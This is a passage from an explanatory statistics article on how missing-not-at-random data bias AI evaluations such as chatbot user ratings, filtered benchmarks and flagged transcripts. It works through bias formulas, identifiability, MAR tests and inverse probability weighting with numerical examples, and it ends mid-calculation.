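# Correcting AI evaluations whose data are missing not at random

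## What does it mean for evaluation data to be missing not at random?

Data are missing not at random when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the other recorded data. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1970s, mostly in surveys that some households decline to answer and in medical studies that some patients leave early. AI evaluations now face it too, because whether an outcome is recorded often depends on whether the model failed. For example, users complain about bad answers more readily than they praise good ones, and benchmark builders keep the questions that models got wrong. A failure rate estimated from such data can be far off, and collecting more of the same data does not make it more accurate. Econometrics and biostatistics offer several ways to correct the estimate, but each relies on some assumption about the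 unobserved outcomes.

Suppose a chatbot has held 10,000 conversations and failed the user in 1,000 of them. Users rate 10% of the failures and 2% of the rest, and they rate accurately. That makes 100 bad ratings and 180 good ones, with 9,720 conversations unrated. The operator, who sees only the ratings, divides 100 by 280 and gets a failure rate of 35.7%, but the true rate is 10%. Since the ratings are accurate, the error comes entirely from which conversations users rated.

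The outcome Y is 1 if a conversation failed and 0 if it did not. The selection indicator R is 1 if someone observed the outcome and 0 if nobody did. X stands for recorded features of the conversation, such as its topic or length. The estimand is the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate, here the failure rate over all 10,000 conversations, E[Y] = 0.10. Averaging the ratings instead estimates E[Y | R = 1], the failure rate among rated conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) sets up the problem of user ratings for language models in the same terms.

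### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. The vocabulary that grew out of that paper, much of it by way of a later textbook by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, has three terms:

- Outcomes are **missing completely at random** (MCAR) if the chance of observing an outcome is the same for every unit: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1).
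- They are **missing at random** (MAR) if that chance may vary with the recorded features but, given those features, not with the outcome: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).
- They are **missing not at random** (MNAR) if the chance still varies with the outcome among units that have the same recorded features.

"Missing at random" (MAR) is a poor name, since data that are MAR can be missing in a highly systematic way. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, give an example adapted from Little and Rubin, a school survey of age, gender and obesity. If some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the gaps are MCAR. If teenagers of a certain age refuse to state their weight, the gaps are MAR, because the school has everyone's age on file. If obese pupils don't report their weight out of embarrassment, the gaps are MNAR.

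The ratings example can take all three forms. In each version, the chatbot fails in 30% of the 2,000 conversations about coding (600 failures) and in 5% of the other 8,000 (400 failures). Users leave 280 ratings in each version, and the only difference is why they leave them.

| Who rates | Coding: bad ratings / all ratings | Other: bad ratings / all ratings | Raw failure rate | Failure rate after weighting by topic |
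|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR: 2.8% of everyone | 17 / 56 | 11 / 224 | 10% | 10% |
| MAR: 10% of coding users, 1% of others | 60 / 200 | 4 / 80 | 22.9% | 10% |
| MNAR: 10% of failures, 2% of successes | 60 / 88 | 40 / 192 | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Under MAR the raw failure rate is more than double the true rate, because coding conversations supply most of the ratings but only a fifth of the traffic. The rates within each topic are still accurate (60 of 200, or 30%, for coding and 4 of 80, or 5%, for the rest), so the operator can weight them by each topic's share of traffic, which gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Under MNAR the same weighting barely changes the estimate. The rated coding conversations fail 68% of the time when the true rate is 30%, and weighting by topic can't correct an error in the rate within a topic.

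Morandi and Viswanathan start with the MAR assumption, using topic as the recorded feature, but they call the assumption strong and then relax it. It is especially strong for ratings, because a bad answer gives the user a reason to click that no topic label captures.

Whether outcomes are MAR also depends on which features the analyst uses, and Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this into their definition in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. A dataset can be MAR given topic and user history but MNAR given topic alone. Adding features does not always help. In a study of how people's sexual identity changed over time in Stockholm, Mathur and colleagues concluded that income should be left out of the analysis because including it created a dependence and shrank the estimated effects toward zero.

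The literature uses the term MAR in two senses, which Seaman, Galati and colleagues distinguish in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013). Rubin's original condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later authors, often while citing Rubin, require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The two readings led the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle to disagree in print over a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan called it MAR, and Diggle answered that it was not, because the chance of observing a value depended on the value, even though none was missing this time. Here MAR has the stricter sense, which is the one that supports claims about how an estimator behaves over repeated samples.

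### The size of the bias

How far off the observed average is has an exact formula. The average outcome among observed units is

E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1),

and the covariance between outcome and selection is, by definition,

Cov(Y, R) = E[YR] − E[Y] P(R = 1).

Dividing the second line by P(R = 1) and putting in the first gives

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1).

In the ratings example, 100 of the 10,000 conversations both failed and were rated, so E[YR] = 0.01. The chance of a rating is 0.028, so the covariance is 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.028 = 0.0072. Dividing this by 0.028 gives 0.257, the gap between the 35.7% failure rate among rated conversations and the 10% rate among all conversations.

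Meng (2018) stresses in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that this is plain algebra and holds for any finite dataset, however it came about, as long as the recorded values are correct. Survey statisticians had an older version that uses each person's probability of responding instead of whether they actually responded. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits it to Bethlehem in 1988.

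The same bias equals the share of units missing times the difference between the observed and unobserved averages. Of the 9,720 unrated conversations, 900 failed, or 9.3%, so the bias is again 0.972 × (35.7% − 9.3%) = 25.7 points. A low response rate does not cause bias by itself, because if rated and unrated conversations failed equally often, an estimate from 280 ratings out of 10,000 would have only ordinary sampling error.

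Evidence from surveys supports this. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), a compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. The Pew Research Center's usual five-day poll had a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one reached 50%, yet the two agreed within statistical error on 77 of 84 comparisons. Nonresponse does bias estimates of volunteering, however. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, and this holds within every demographic group, so the usual adjustments for characteristics such as age and sex leave the bias in place. These data are MNAR and closely resemble the bottom row of the table above.

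Even a weak link between outcome and selection causes a large error when only a small share of units is selected. AI evaluations often have outcomes for a few percent of their traffic or less.

### How AI evaluations lose outcomes

Some benchmark builders write many candidate questions, try them on a panel of models and keep the ones the models get wrong. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark built partly this way, checks whether the filter also lowers the scores of newer models from the companies whose models were on the panel. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful output, tend to keep the prompts that worked, so a success rate computed on those prompts reflects how they were selected more than how the model behaves. Users choose whether to leave ratings. Companies have people read only the transcripts that an automated monitor flags.

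Like a flagging system, a clinical model can affect which outcomes are observed. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that advises clinicians against ordering laboratory tests whose results it can predict. When clinicians follow the advice, the test isn't done, so labels are missing for the cases the model predicted with the most confidence. Evaluated only on the tests that were still done, the model appeared up to 20% worse at distinguishing normal from abnormal results than it was. Corbin and colleagues warn that an underestimate this large could lead to a useful model being switched off.

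Whether a refusal counts as missing data depends on the estimand. Suppose a model declines 100 of 500 benchmark questions and answers 320 of the other 400 correctly. It has scored 80% on the questions it answered and 64% on all the questions it was asked. If the estimand is how often a person who asks gets a correct answer, nothing is missing. Each refusal counts as a failure to give a correct answer, and dropping it from the denominator is a mistake. If the estimand is how often the model would be right if it did answer, 100 outcomes are missing, and probably not at random, since the questions that trigger refusals differ from the rest. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with slow connections and exceeded rate limits, as sources of MCAR gaps. That seems right for rate limits, which don't depend on a question's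 content, but doubtful for refusals.

What an evaluator can do about any of these filters depends mostly on what became of the units that did not pass.

**The units can be rerun.** A benchmark builder who kept the rejected questions can still give them to a model and grade the answers. The outcomes are missing only because nobody has collected them yet. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark's evaluator chooses which tasks to query and grade, and so can draw them at random.

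**The units are on record, but their outcomes are missing.** Statisticians call such data censored. Examples include the 9,720 unrated conversations and unflagged transcripts in a log. The operator knows how many there are and can compare their topics and lengths with those of the rated conversations. Nobody can recover what the user would have clicked. A person or another model can still read the conversation and grade it, but that grade may not match the rating the user would have given. Most of the corrections from econometrics and biostatistics are designed for this situation.

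**Data are truncated when the unselected units left no record.** If the operator had stored only the rated conversations, it would have 100 bad ratings and 180 good ones, and could not tell whether they came from 300 conversations or 3 million. Collections of successful attack prompts are often truncated because the people who wrote them did not save the failed attempts. P(R = 1) is then unknown, and there are no features of unselected units to compare. The evaluator must either make a strong assumption about the shape of the missing part of the distribution or choose a narrower estimand.

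A filter's situation can change. For example, a builder who deletes the questions that models solved, perhaps only for tidiness, turns units that could have been rerun into truncated data.

### What "identified" means, and why more data does not help

An estimand is identified if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Equivalently, different values of the estimand must imply different distributions of the observable data (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*), because no amount of data can distinguish values that imply the same distribution. The assumptions include beliefs about how the data were collected, so identification always rests on some model of the selection, even if that model is only that the data were drawn at random.

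The true failure rate in the ratings example fails Lewbel's test. All of the following chatbots would leave the operator with 100 bad ratings, 180 good ones and 9,720 blanks:

| Failures among 10,000 conversations | Share of failures that users rate | Share of successes that users rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2% |
| 3,571 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 3.6% |

There are three unknowns, the failure rate and the two rating rates, but the data determine only two numbers. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem within each of their topic clusters, where every combination along a line fitted the feedback equally well. Mohan and Pearl conclude more generally that when a quantity is not recoverable in this sense, "no algorithm, however smart" will estimate it consistently, meaning with an error that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

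If the operator knew from another source that satisfied users rate 2% of their conversations, it could divide 180 by 0.02 to get 9,000 successes, then find the 1,000 failures by subtraction. So MNAR data can still be corrected, but only if the missing number comes from outside the ratings.

Some estimates from the same data can still be correct under MNAR. Of the 100 failures that users rated, 60 concern coding, which matches the true share of 600 in 1,000, because users rate failed coding conversations and other failed conversations at the same 10% rate. Corbin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10,000 cases each. When one class of outcome was twice as likely to be observed as the other, which is MNAR, the model's sensitivity (the share of true positives it catches) stayed at its correct value of 0.75, although its predicted probabilities no longer matched the observed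 frequencies. When selection depended only on recorded features, which is MAR, the uncorrected sensitivity fell to 0.63 if selection favoured hard cases and rose to 0.85 if it favoured easy ones. MAR is easier to correct for, but uncorrected estimates can be less accurate under MAR than under MNAR.

Collecting more ratings does not reduce the bias, because Cov(Y, R)/P(R = 1) does not depend on the sample size. With 280 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 30% to 41%. If the chatbot held a million conversations and its users behaved the same way, it would receive 28,000 ratings, and the interval would narrow to between 35.2% and 36.3%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 10%, and the narrower one makes the estimate look much more reliable.

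*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* includes an experiment of this kind on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The sampling favoured replies that users had rejected, and the estimate of mean satisfaction did not correct for this. The bias persisted as the labelling budget grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Adding machine predictions to the human labels did not remove the bias, because the errors of those predictions were measured on the same skewed sample. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, make a similar point about grading. If a language model used as a judge favours long answers, and no unbiased human labels exist, then judging more answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

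Meng measured the value of such data by the size of the simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. In the 2016 American presidential election, survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate on average than a simple random sample of about 400. The equivalent sample size is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by the squared correlation, where f is the share of the population observed. In the ratings example, f is 0.028 and the correlation between failing and getting a rating is 0.145, so the 280 ratings are equivalent to between one and two conversations drawn at random.

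## Can the observed data reveal how they were selected?

In general, the observed data cannot reveal how they were selected. As the previous section showed, chatbots with very different failure rates can produce the same 100 bad ratings, 180 good ones and 9,720 blanks. The table below lists three of these chatbots and adds the number of failures among their unrated conversations.

| True failure rate | Share of failures rated | Share of successes rated | Failures among the 9,720 unrated conversations |
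|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 900 (9.3%) |
| 35.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3,471 (35.7%) |
| 50% | 2% | 3.6% | 4,900 (50.4%) |

The operator never sees anything that differs between the rows. The same construction works for almost any failure rate p. Let users rate a share 0.01/p of the failures and a share 0.018/(1 − p) of the successes. Each conversation then has a 1% chance of a bad rating, a 1.8% chance of a good one and a 97.2% chance of none, whatever p is. Both shares are valid probabilities as long as p lies between 1% and 98.2%. The likelihood, meaning the probability that a model assigns to the data, is proportional to

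0.01^100 × 0.018^180 × 0.972^9720,

and p does not appear in it. Choosing the model with the highest likelihood therefore can't settle which chatbot the operator has.

### Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

In the middle row, users rate failures and successes equally often, so those ratings are MCAR and therefore also MAR. A model with no selection on the outcome fits the data exactly as well as the true one. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that, in general, for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model with exactly the same fit.

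The proof is constructive, and it is short when there is a single outcome Y and features X recorded for every unit. A fitted MNAR model implies three things:

- the chance of observing an outcome, P(R = 1 | X)
- the distribution of observed outcomes, P(Y | X, R = 1)
- the distribution of unobserved outcomes, P(Y | X, R = 0)

We can keep the model's P(R | X) and P(Y | X, R = 1) and replace its P(Y | X, R = 0) with a copy of P(Y | X, R = 1). The new model is MAR, because observed and unobserved units with the same features now have the same distribution of outcomes. It also fits the data exactly as well as the original. An observed unit contributes P(R = 1 | X) × P(Y | X, R = 1) to the likelihood, which the replacement doesn't change. An unobserved unit contributes P(R = 0 | X) times the sum of P(Y | X, R = 0) over all possible outcomes, and that sum is 1 for any distribution.

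In the ratings example with topics, the MAR counterpart of the true model assumes that unrated conversations fail as often as rated ones on the same topic, which is 68% of the time for coding and 21% for the rest. The resulting overall failure rate is 30.3%, the same as the estimate from weighting by topic, while the true rate is 10%.

Statisticians do test MAR against MNAR, but only within a chosen family of models. An analyst who is sure that scores follow a bell curve can read a lopsided histogram as a sign that some scores are missing, while one who thinks the scores were lopsided to begin with will see no evidence of selection in it. As Molenberghs and colleagues point out, such a test depends on the MNAR model being right, and the data can support that model only as far as it fits the observed values.

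### A good fit can go with a bad estimate

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken about a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. The survey asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote, and about a quarter left at least one question unanswered. Abstentions counted as votes against, so the quantity to estimate was the share of people who would turn out and vote yes. In the plebiscite, that share was 88.5%.

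Four MNAR models reproduced the survey's observed counts perfectly and had identical likelihoods, so the counts could not distinguish between them. Their estimates were 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%, and none of their confidence intervals contained the true figure of 88.5%. In the model that gave 74.1%, the chance of leaving a question blank depended on the person's answer to that same question, while in the model that gave 86.7%, it depended on the answer to the other question. The worst-fitting of the nine models assumed the data were missing completely at random (MCAR), but its estimate of 89.2% was within a point of the true figure.

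The MAR counterparts of the four well-fitting models also all gave 89.2%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this agreement, along with the estimate's closeness to the plebiscite result, as support for using MAR as the main analysis. The agreement is weak support, because models that fit the observed counts perfectly all have the same MAR counterpart and so must agree. The closeness to the plebiscite result is real evidence about this survey, but that evidence comes from the vote, not from the survey data.

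Cross-validation has the same limitation, because it scores a model on observed data that the analyst held back. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated user ratings on 10,232 chatbot answers, of which GPT-4 had graded 62.5% as good. Three of their models had nearly tied cross-validation scores of −133.6, −134.7 and −135.1, where higher is better. These models' estimates of the share of good answers were off by 8, 26 and 32 points. A fourth model scored far worse, at −220.9, but its 22-point error was smaller than two of the other three.

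A posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data, can't tell these models apart either. Morandi and Viswanathan reasonably treat a failed check as a sign that something in the model is wrong, but a pass is much less informative. The model that was off by 26 points assumed that, within a topic, good and bad answers were equally likely to get a rating, and it still fitted the observed counts well. Morandi and Viswanathan advise testing corrections on synthetic data with known outcomes instead. Such a test shows whether a correction works under the selection rule the analyst programmed, but not whether real users follow that rule.

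### What missing-data graphs can test

Some assumptions about selection have consequences that an analyst can check. Mohan and Pearl draw the assumptions as a graph, with a node for each variable and selection indicator and an arrow from each cause to its effect. An analyst who leaves out an arrow between two nodes is claiming that they are independent, at least when certain other nodes are held fixed. The analyst can test that claim if it can be restated using only observed values.

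MCAR is easy to test when a feature is recorded for every conversation. In the MNAR version of the ratings example, users rated 88 of the 2,000 coding conversations (4.4%) and 192 of the other 8,000 (2.4%). Under MCAR the two rates would differ only by chance, and this gap is much too large for that, so the operator can reject MCAR.

MAR is harder to test, and Mohan and Pearl show that it can be tested only if at least two variables have missing values. If only one does, the analyst would need to compare rated and unrated outcomes, but can fill in the unrated ones only by assuming the independence being tested, so the filled-in data will always pass the test.

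Now suppose that staff also grade some of the conversations, so that both user ratings and staff grades have gaps. If the data are MAR given topic, the share of bad ratings among rated coding conversations should be the same whether or not staff graded them. Suppose staff graded 40 of the 88, and 36 of those had bad ratings, compared with 24 of the other 48. The shares, 90% and 50%, are too far apart for MAR to hold. Staff probably picked conversations partly for their ratings or for whatever caused those ratings. Equal shares would not have verified MAR, though, because users could still be rating failures more often than successes.

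This is compatible with the finding that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart, because the two papers define MAR differently. Molenberghs and colleagues let the chance that a value is missing depend on anything observed for that unit, including the user's rating if there is one. Mohan and Pearl let it depend only on features recorded for every unit, which is a stronger assumption and so easier to refute. When only one outcome has missing values, the two definitions agree and MAR is untestable under both.

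*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) identifies restrictions that the earlier criterion misses. For example, some medical records may lack a smoking status, a bronchitis diagnosis, or both. A simple model assumes that clinics record smoking status at random, and that doctors decide whether to test for bronchitis based only on what the file shows about smoking. If both variables are yes-or-no, this model has seven unknown numbers and the data supply eight, so the data can contradict it. The test weights the patients with a diagnosis to represent everyone, then checks whether bronchitis is related to having a smoking status on file.

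A failed test shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one. Perhaps doctors ask about smoking when they suspect bronchitis, or order the bronchitis test because of symptoms that aren't in the file. Adding an arrow from bronchitis to the recording of smoking status gives the model eight unknowns and makes it saturated, meaning that it can match any data. Nabi and Bhattacharya note that a model whose only assumption is that no value affects its own chance of being recorded is also saturated. Data therefore can't test that assumption, which is unfortunate for AI evaluation, where the main worry is usually that failures are more likely, or less likely, to be recorded because they are failures.

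Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a rougher check, dividing the conversations into finer topics to see whether the corrected estimate moves. In the ratings example it drops from 35.7% with no topics to 30.3% with two, a sign that selection varies in ways the coarser analysis missed. But a stable estimate can still be wrong. If every topic had a 10% failure rate and users in each rated 10% of failures and 2% of successes, the estimate would stay at 35.7% however finely the operator divided the topics.

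### Early and late responders

Survey researchers often compare people who answer at once with people who answer only after reminders. The method dates back to 1939 and relies on the assumption that late responders resemble people who never respond. A difference between early and late answers is evidence that responding is related to the outcome. Many researchers also use the late answers to estimate the missing ones.

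The ratings example shows how this can fail. Suppose the operator asks users again to rate the 9,720 unrated conversations, and they again rate 10% of the failures and 2% of the successes. The operator receives 90 bad ratings and 176 good ones. The bad share is 33.8% in the second round and 35.7% in the first, a difference well within sampling error. The operator would probably conclude that the ratings were representative, although the true failure rate is 10%.

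A Norwegian health survey may have had this problem. *Revisiting the continuum of resistance model in the digital age* (Clarsen, Skogen and colleagues, 2021) compared three waves of respondents to a survey with a 41.5% response rate. The waves differed by at most 2.6 percentage points on each of ten health-related outcomes. The researchers doubted that non-respondents were as similar to respondents as the waves were to each other, because an earlier survey in the same county had found substantially more mental and physical illness among people who did not take part.

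In *Using Survey Participants to Estimate the Impact of Nonparticipation*, Lin and Schaeffer (1993) tested a correction for nonparticipation against court records of child support for 1,386 Wisconsin divorce cases, including parents who never gave an interview. The method used parents who refused at first and later agreed as stand-ins for those who refused for good, and treated parents nobody had reached as a mixture of respondents and refusers. According to the court records, interviewed fathers had paid an average of $2,790 in a year, and all fathers $2,381. The correction should have lowered the estimate but raised it to $2,875. It also moved the estimate in the wrong direction for the amount fathers owed and for both amounts among mothers. The fathers whom interviewers could not locate had paid an average of only about $1,500, but the method assigned them the higher averages of fathers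 who did give interviews.

People fail to respond for different reasons, so late responders may resemble only some nonrespondents. *The Effect of Low Survey Response Rates on Estimates of Alcohol Consumption* found that late responders to a New Zealand survey were demographically similar to people who never replied, while people who actively refused looked more like early responders.

A second round of answers adds information, but not enough to identify the estimand. Miao, Li and Sun (2021) point out in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* that two rounds of a yes-or-no question supply four numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and a response rate for each outcome in each round. To identify the true rate, they assume that the outcome affects the odds of responding equally in both rounds. This is plausible if, say, the same embarrassment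 holds people back each time, but they acknowledge that it can't be tested with the observed data.

The assumption happens to be true in the ratings example, and using it recovers a failure rate of about 10%. But the estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second round had brought 95 bad ratings and 171 good ones, a change of five ratings, the same calculation would give 35.7%.

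Randomising the effort to get responses is a cleaner test than comparing early with late answers. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues randomly assigned incentives for taking part in a labour-market survey. Because the incentives were random, a difference in average answers between incentive groups indicates that participation is related to the outcome, and they found substantial bias this way. An AI company could similarly show a more prominent rating request to a random half of its users. But if the request doubled the rating rate for both failures and successes, the share of bad ratings would stay at 35.7% in both halves, and the test would miss the bias.

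### Outcomes obtained later

The plebiscite and the Wisconsin court records exposed errors because they supplied outcomes for people whose answers were missing. Grading unrated conversations would likewise distinguish the three chatbots at the start of this section. In a random sample of 100 unrated conversations, about 9 would be failures for the first chatbot, 36 for the second and 50 for the third. A result near 9 would rule out the second and third.

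This works only if the new outcomes measure the same thing as the old ones and don't have a selection problem of their own. A staff member may call a conversation a success when the user would have called it a failure. If the operator follows up only with users who are easy to reach, the follow-up has its own selection indicator, and the original problem remains for everyone it missed. Morandi and Viswanathan propose comparing a corrected estimate with the average of a small set of human-graded conversations and treating the gap as the remaining bias. This comparison is sound if people graded a random sample of conversations, but not if they picked the ones that looked interesting.

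### Where the missing information comes from

Any correction for MNAR data needs information from outside the data, so a good way to judge one is by the source of that information. The best source is a selection rule that the evaluator set and recorded. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* cites Molenberghs and colleagues in arguing that evaluations should start from a probability sample, where the evaluator knows every unit's chance of selection.

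Some information that looks external is derived from the observed data itself. Morandi and Viswanathan's most accurate model relies on prior estimates of how often satisfied users leave ratings and how much more often dissatisfied users do. They suggest that an operator can set both from the counts on a feedback dashboard. Those counts depend on both users' rating habits and the chatbot's quality, so deriving the estimates requires a guess about quality. The suggested shortcut is to assume that half of all conversations go well. In the ratings example, this gives rating rates of 3.6% for satisfied users and 2% for dissatisfied ones. These are exactly the third chatbot's rates because its failure rate is 50%, the figure the operator assumed. The model allows for error in its starting values, but the true ratio of the dissatisfied users' rating rate to the satisfied users' rate is 5, while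 the shortcut gives 0.56, more than three standard deviations away on the scale the model uses.

An operator who had graded a random sample of last month's conversations, rated and unrated, could estimate that month's failure rate. Dividing the number of bad ratings by the estimated number of failures would then give the rate at which users rate failures, and dividing the number of good ratings by the estimated number of successes would give the rate for successes. Applying those rates to this month's ratings assumes that users' rating habits haven't changed, which the operator can check by grading another sample.

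## When does inverse probability weighting remove the bias?

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) removes the bias if the data are missing at random (MAR) given the features used to build the weights, and if every kind of unit has some chance of having its outcome observed. The method weights each observed unit by one over its propensity, the probability of observing its outcome. If users rate 1% of some kind of conversation, each rated conversation of that kind counts as 100.

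In the same example of 10,000 conversations, suppose users rate 8% of the 2,000 coding conversations and 1% of the 8,000 non-coding ones, whether or not the chatbot failed. As before, it fails in 30% of the coding conversations and 5% of the others. The operator receives 160 coding ratings, 48 of them bad, and 80 non-coding ratings, 4 of them bad. The raw failure rate is 52 out of 240, or 21.7%. Each coding rating has a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5 and each non-coding rating a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The weighted number of failures is therefore 48 × 12.5 + 4 × 100 = 1,000, or 10% of all conversations, which is the true failure rate.

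### Why the weights work

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the basic estimator in 1952. With N units, and π(X) for the propensity P(R = 1 | X), it is

(1/N) × Σ RY/π(X),

where the sum runs over all units and unobserved ones contribute zero. Under MAR, R and Y are independent among units with the same features, so

E[RY/π(X) | X] = P(R = 1 | X) × E[Y | X] / π(X) = E[Y | X].

The propensity cancels. Averaging over the features then gives E[Y], so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased if the propensities are correct.

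It can also be very noisy. Suppose that every conversation had failed and that, by ordinary luck, users rated 90 chats instead of the expected 80. The estimator would give (160 × 12.5 + 90 × 100)/10,000, a failure rate of 110%. The normalised version, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

Σ RY/π(X) ÷ Σ R/π(X).

With 90 chat ratings, the top and bottom of this fraction both equal 11,000, so the estimate is 100%. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) attributes the Hájek estimator's usual advantage to this tendency of the two sums to rise and fall together. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the advantage is common but not guaranteed. The estimator is also not exactly unbiased, because it is a ratio of two random sums. When units enter the sample independently,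 its bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the expected sample size, according to *Worth Weighting?* (2017), and it often has the smaller average squared error.

An operator seldom knows the propensities, so they usually have to be estimated. The operator can use the share of conversations rated in each topic or, when there are many features, a regression that predicts who leaves a rating. With one share per topic, the two estimators are equal, and both reduce to the earlier weighting by share of traffic. Either way, the operator needs the features of the unrated conversations, so IPW suits censored data but not truncated data.

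When the propensities are estimated, inverse probability weighting also assumes that the model of selection is correct. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about evaluations in which a language model has graded every output and people have reviewed only some. The selection model can include the language model's grade as a feature, but the weights are still accurate only if the selection model correctly estimates each output's probability of human review.

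### Units with no chance of selection

The derivation divides by the propensity π(X), so it fails wherever π(X) is zero. Suppose 1,000 of the conversations came through a programming interface with no rating button. No rated conversation can represent them, however many ratings the operator collects. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of unit has some chance of selection. According to *Inverse-Probability-Weighted Wavelet Estimation of Regression Derivatives Under Missing-at-Random Responses*, the variance of the estimate may then grow without limit, and the data may not identify the estimand.

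The usual remedy is to narrow the estimand. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) gives the example of a medical trial that enrolled only patients under 85, and advises applying the same age limit to the target population. The operator could likewise report a failure rate only for conversations that had a rating button. To include the other 1,000, it would have to assume that they fail at a similar rate, which it cannot test with the ratings.

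Positivity can fail even when the evaluator wrote the selection rule. In adaptive testing, a program picks each benchmark question based on the model's answers so far, usually favouring questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Intervention* recommends correcting the resulting scores with IPW, since the program's rule supplies the propensities. The data are also MAR, because the program chooses each question before seeing the answer to it. But if the program always picks the most informative question, every other question has zero probability of being picked at that step, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. The chapter also describes a version that can satisfy positivity because it picks questions at random, giving more informative ones a higher probability.

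### When failures attract more ratings

Now suppose users rate failures five times as often as successes within each topic. They rate 20% of failed coding conversations and 4% of successful ones, and 5% of failed chats and 1% of successful ones.

| Topic | True failure rate | Bad ratings | Good ratings | Failure rate among rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (2,000) | 30% | 120 | 56 | 68.2% |
| Chats (8,000) | 5% | 20 | 76 | 20.8% |
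| All (10,000) | 10% | 140 | 132 | 51.5% |

Weighting by topic lowers the estimate from 51.5% to 0.2 × 68.2% + 0.8 × 20.8% = 30.3%. The first section's MNAR example gives the same figure because, in both cases, topic weights cannot correct the failure rate within a topic.

The earlier derivation gives the size of the remaining bias. Without MAR, the expected value of RY/π(X) within a topic is no longer E[Y | X] but

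E[Y | X] + Cov(Y, R | X)/π(X).

This is the bias formula from the first section, applied within each topic. It gives 38.2 points for coding and 15.8 for chats. Their traffic-weighted average is 20.3 points, the difference between 30.3% and 10%. A better estimate of π(X) would not help, because these propensities are already exact given the topic. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which weights built from exact feature-based propensities failed in the same way.

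Weights based on P(R = 1 | X, Y), the chance of a rating given both the topic and the outcome, would remove the bias. The 120 bad coding ratings would each count 1/0.20 = 5 times and the 20 bad chat ratings 1/0.05 = 20 times, for 600 + 400 = 1,000 failures. The 56 good coding ratings would each count 25 times and the 76 good chat ratings 100 times, for 9,000 successes. The weighted failure rate would again be 10%, even though the data are MNAR.

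The difficulty is learning these propensities. An ordinary regression of R on X and Y needs the outcomes of the unrated conversations, which are missing. Bayes' rule gives another route:

P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) × P(R = 1 | X) / P(Y = 1 | X).

For coding, this is 0.682 × 0.088 / 0.30 = 0.20. The operator can get the first two numbers from the ratings, but the third, 0.30, is the failure rate it is trying to estimate.

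Recommender systems have the same problem, because people tend to rate the films and songs they like. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) takes the denominator from a small extra dataset in which users rated randomly chosen items. It also lets the propensity depend on both the item and the rating. This requires an estimate for every combination of the two, which leaves so little data for each that the estimates need smoothing. The effort makes sense for recommender systems because their builders want to train a model on the large biased dataset and have too few random ratings to train on. An operator who only wants this month's failure rate could estimate it directly from the random sample.

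### A few ratings can carry most of the weight

Even correct weights can make the estimate sensitive to individual ratings. In the MAR version, the 80 chat ratings represent 80% of the traffic, so if one of the 76 good ratings had been bad, the estimate would have risen from 10% to 11%.

A common summary of this cost is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

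10,000² / (160 × 12.5² + 80 × 100²) = 121,

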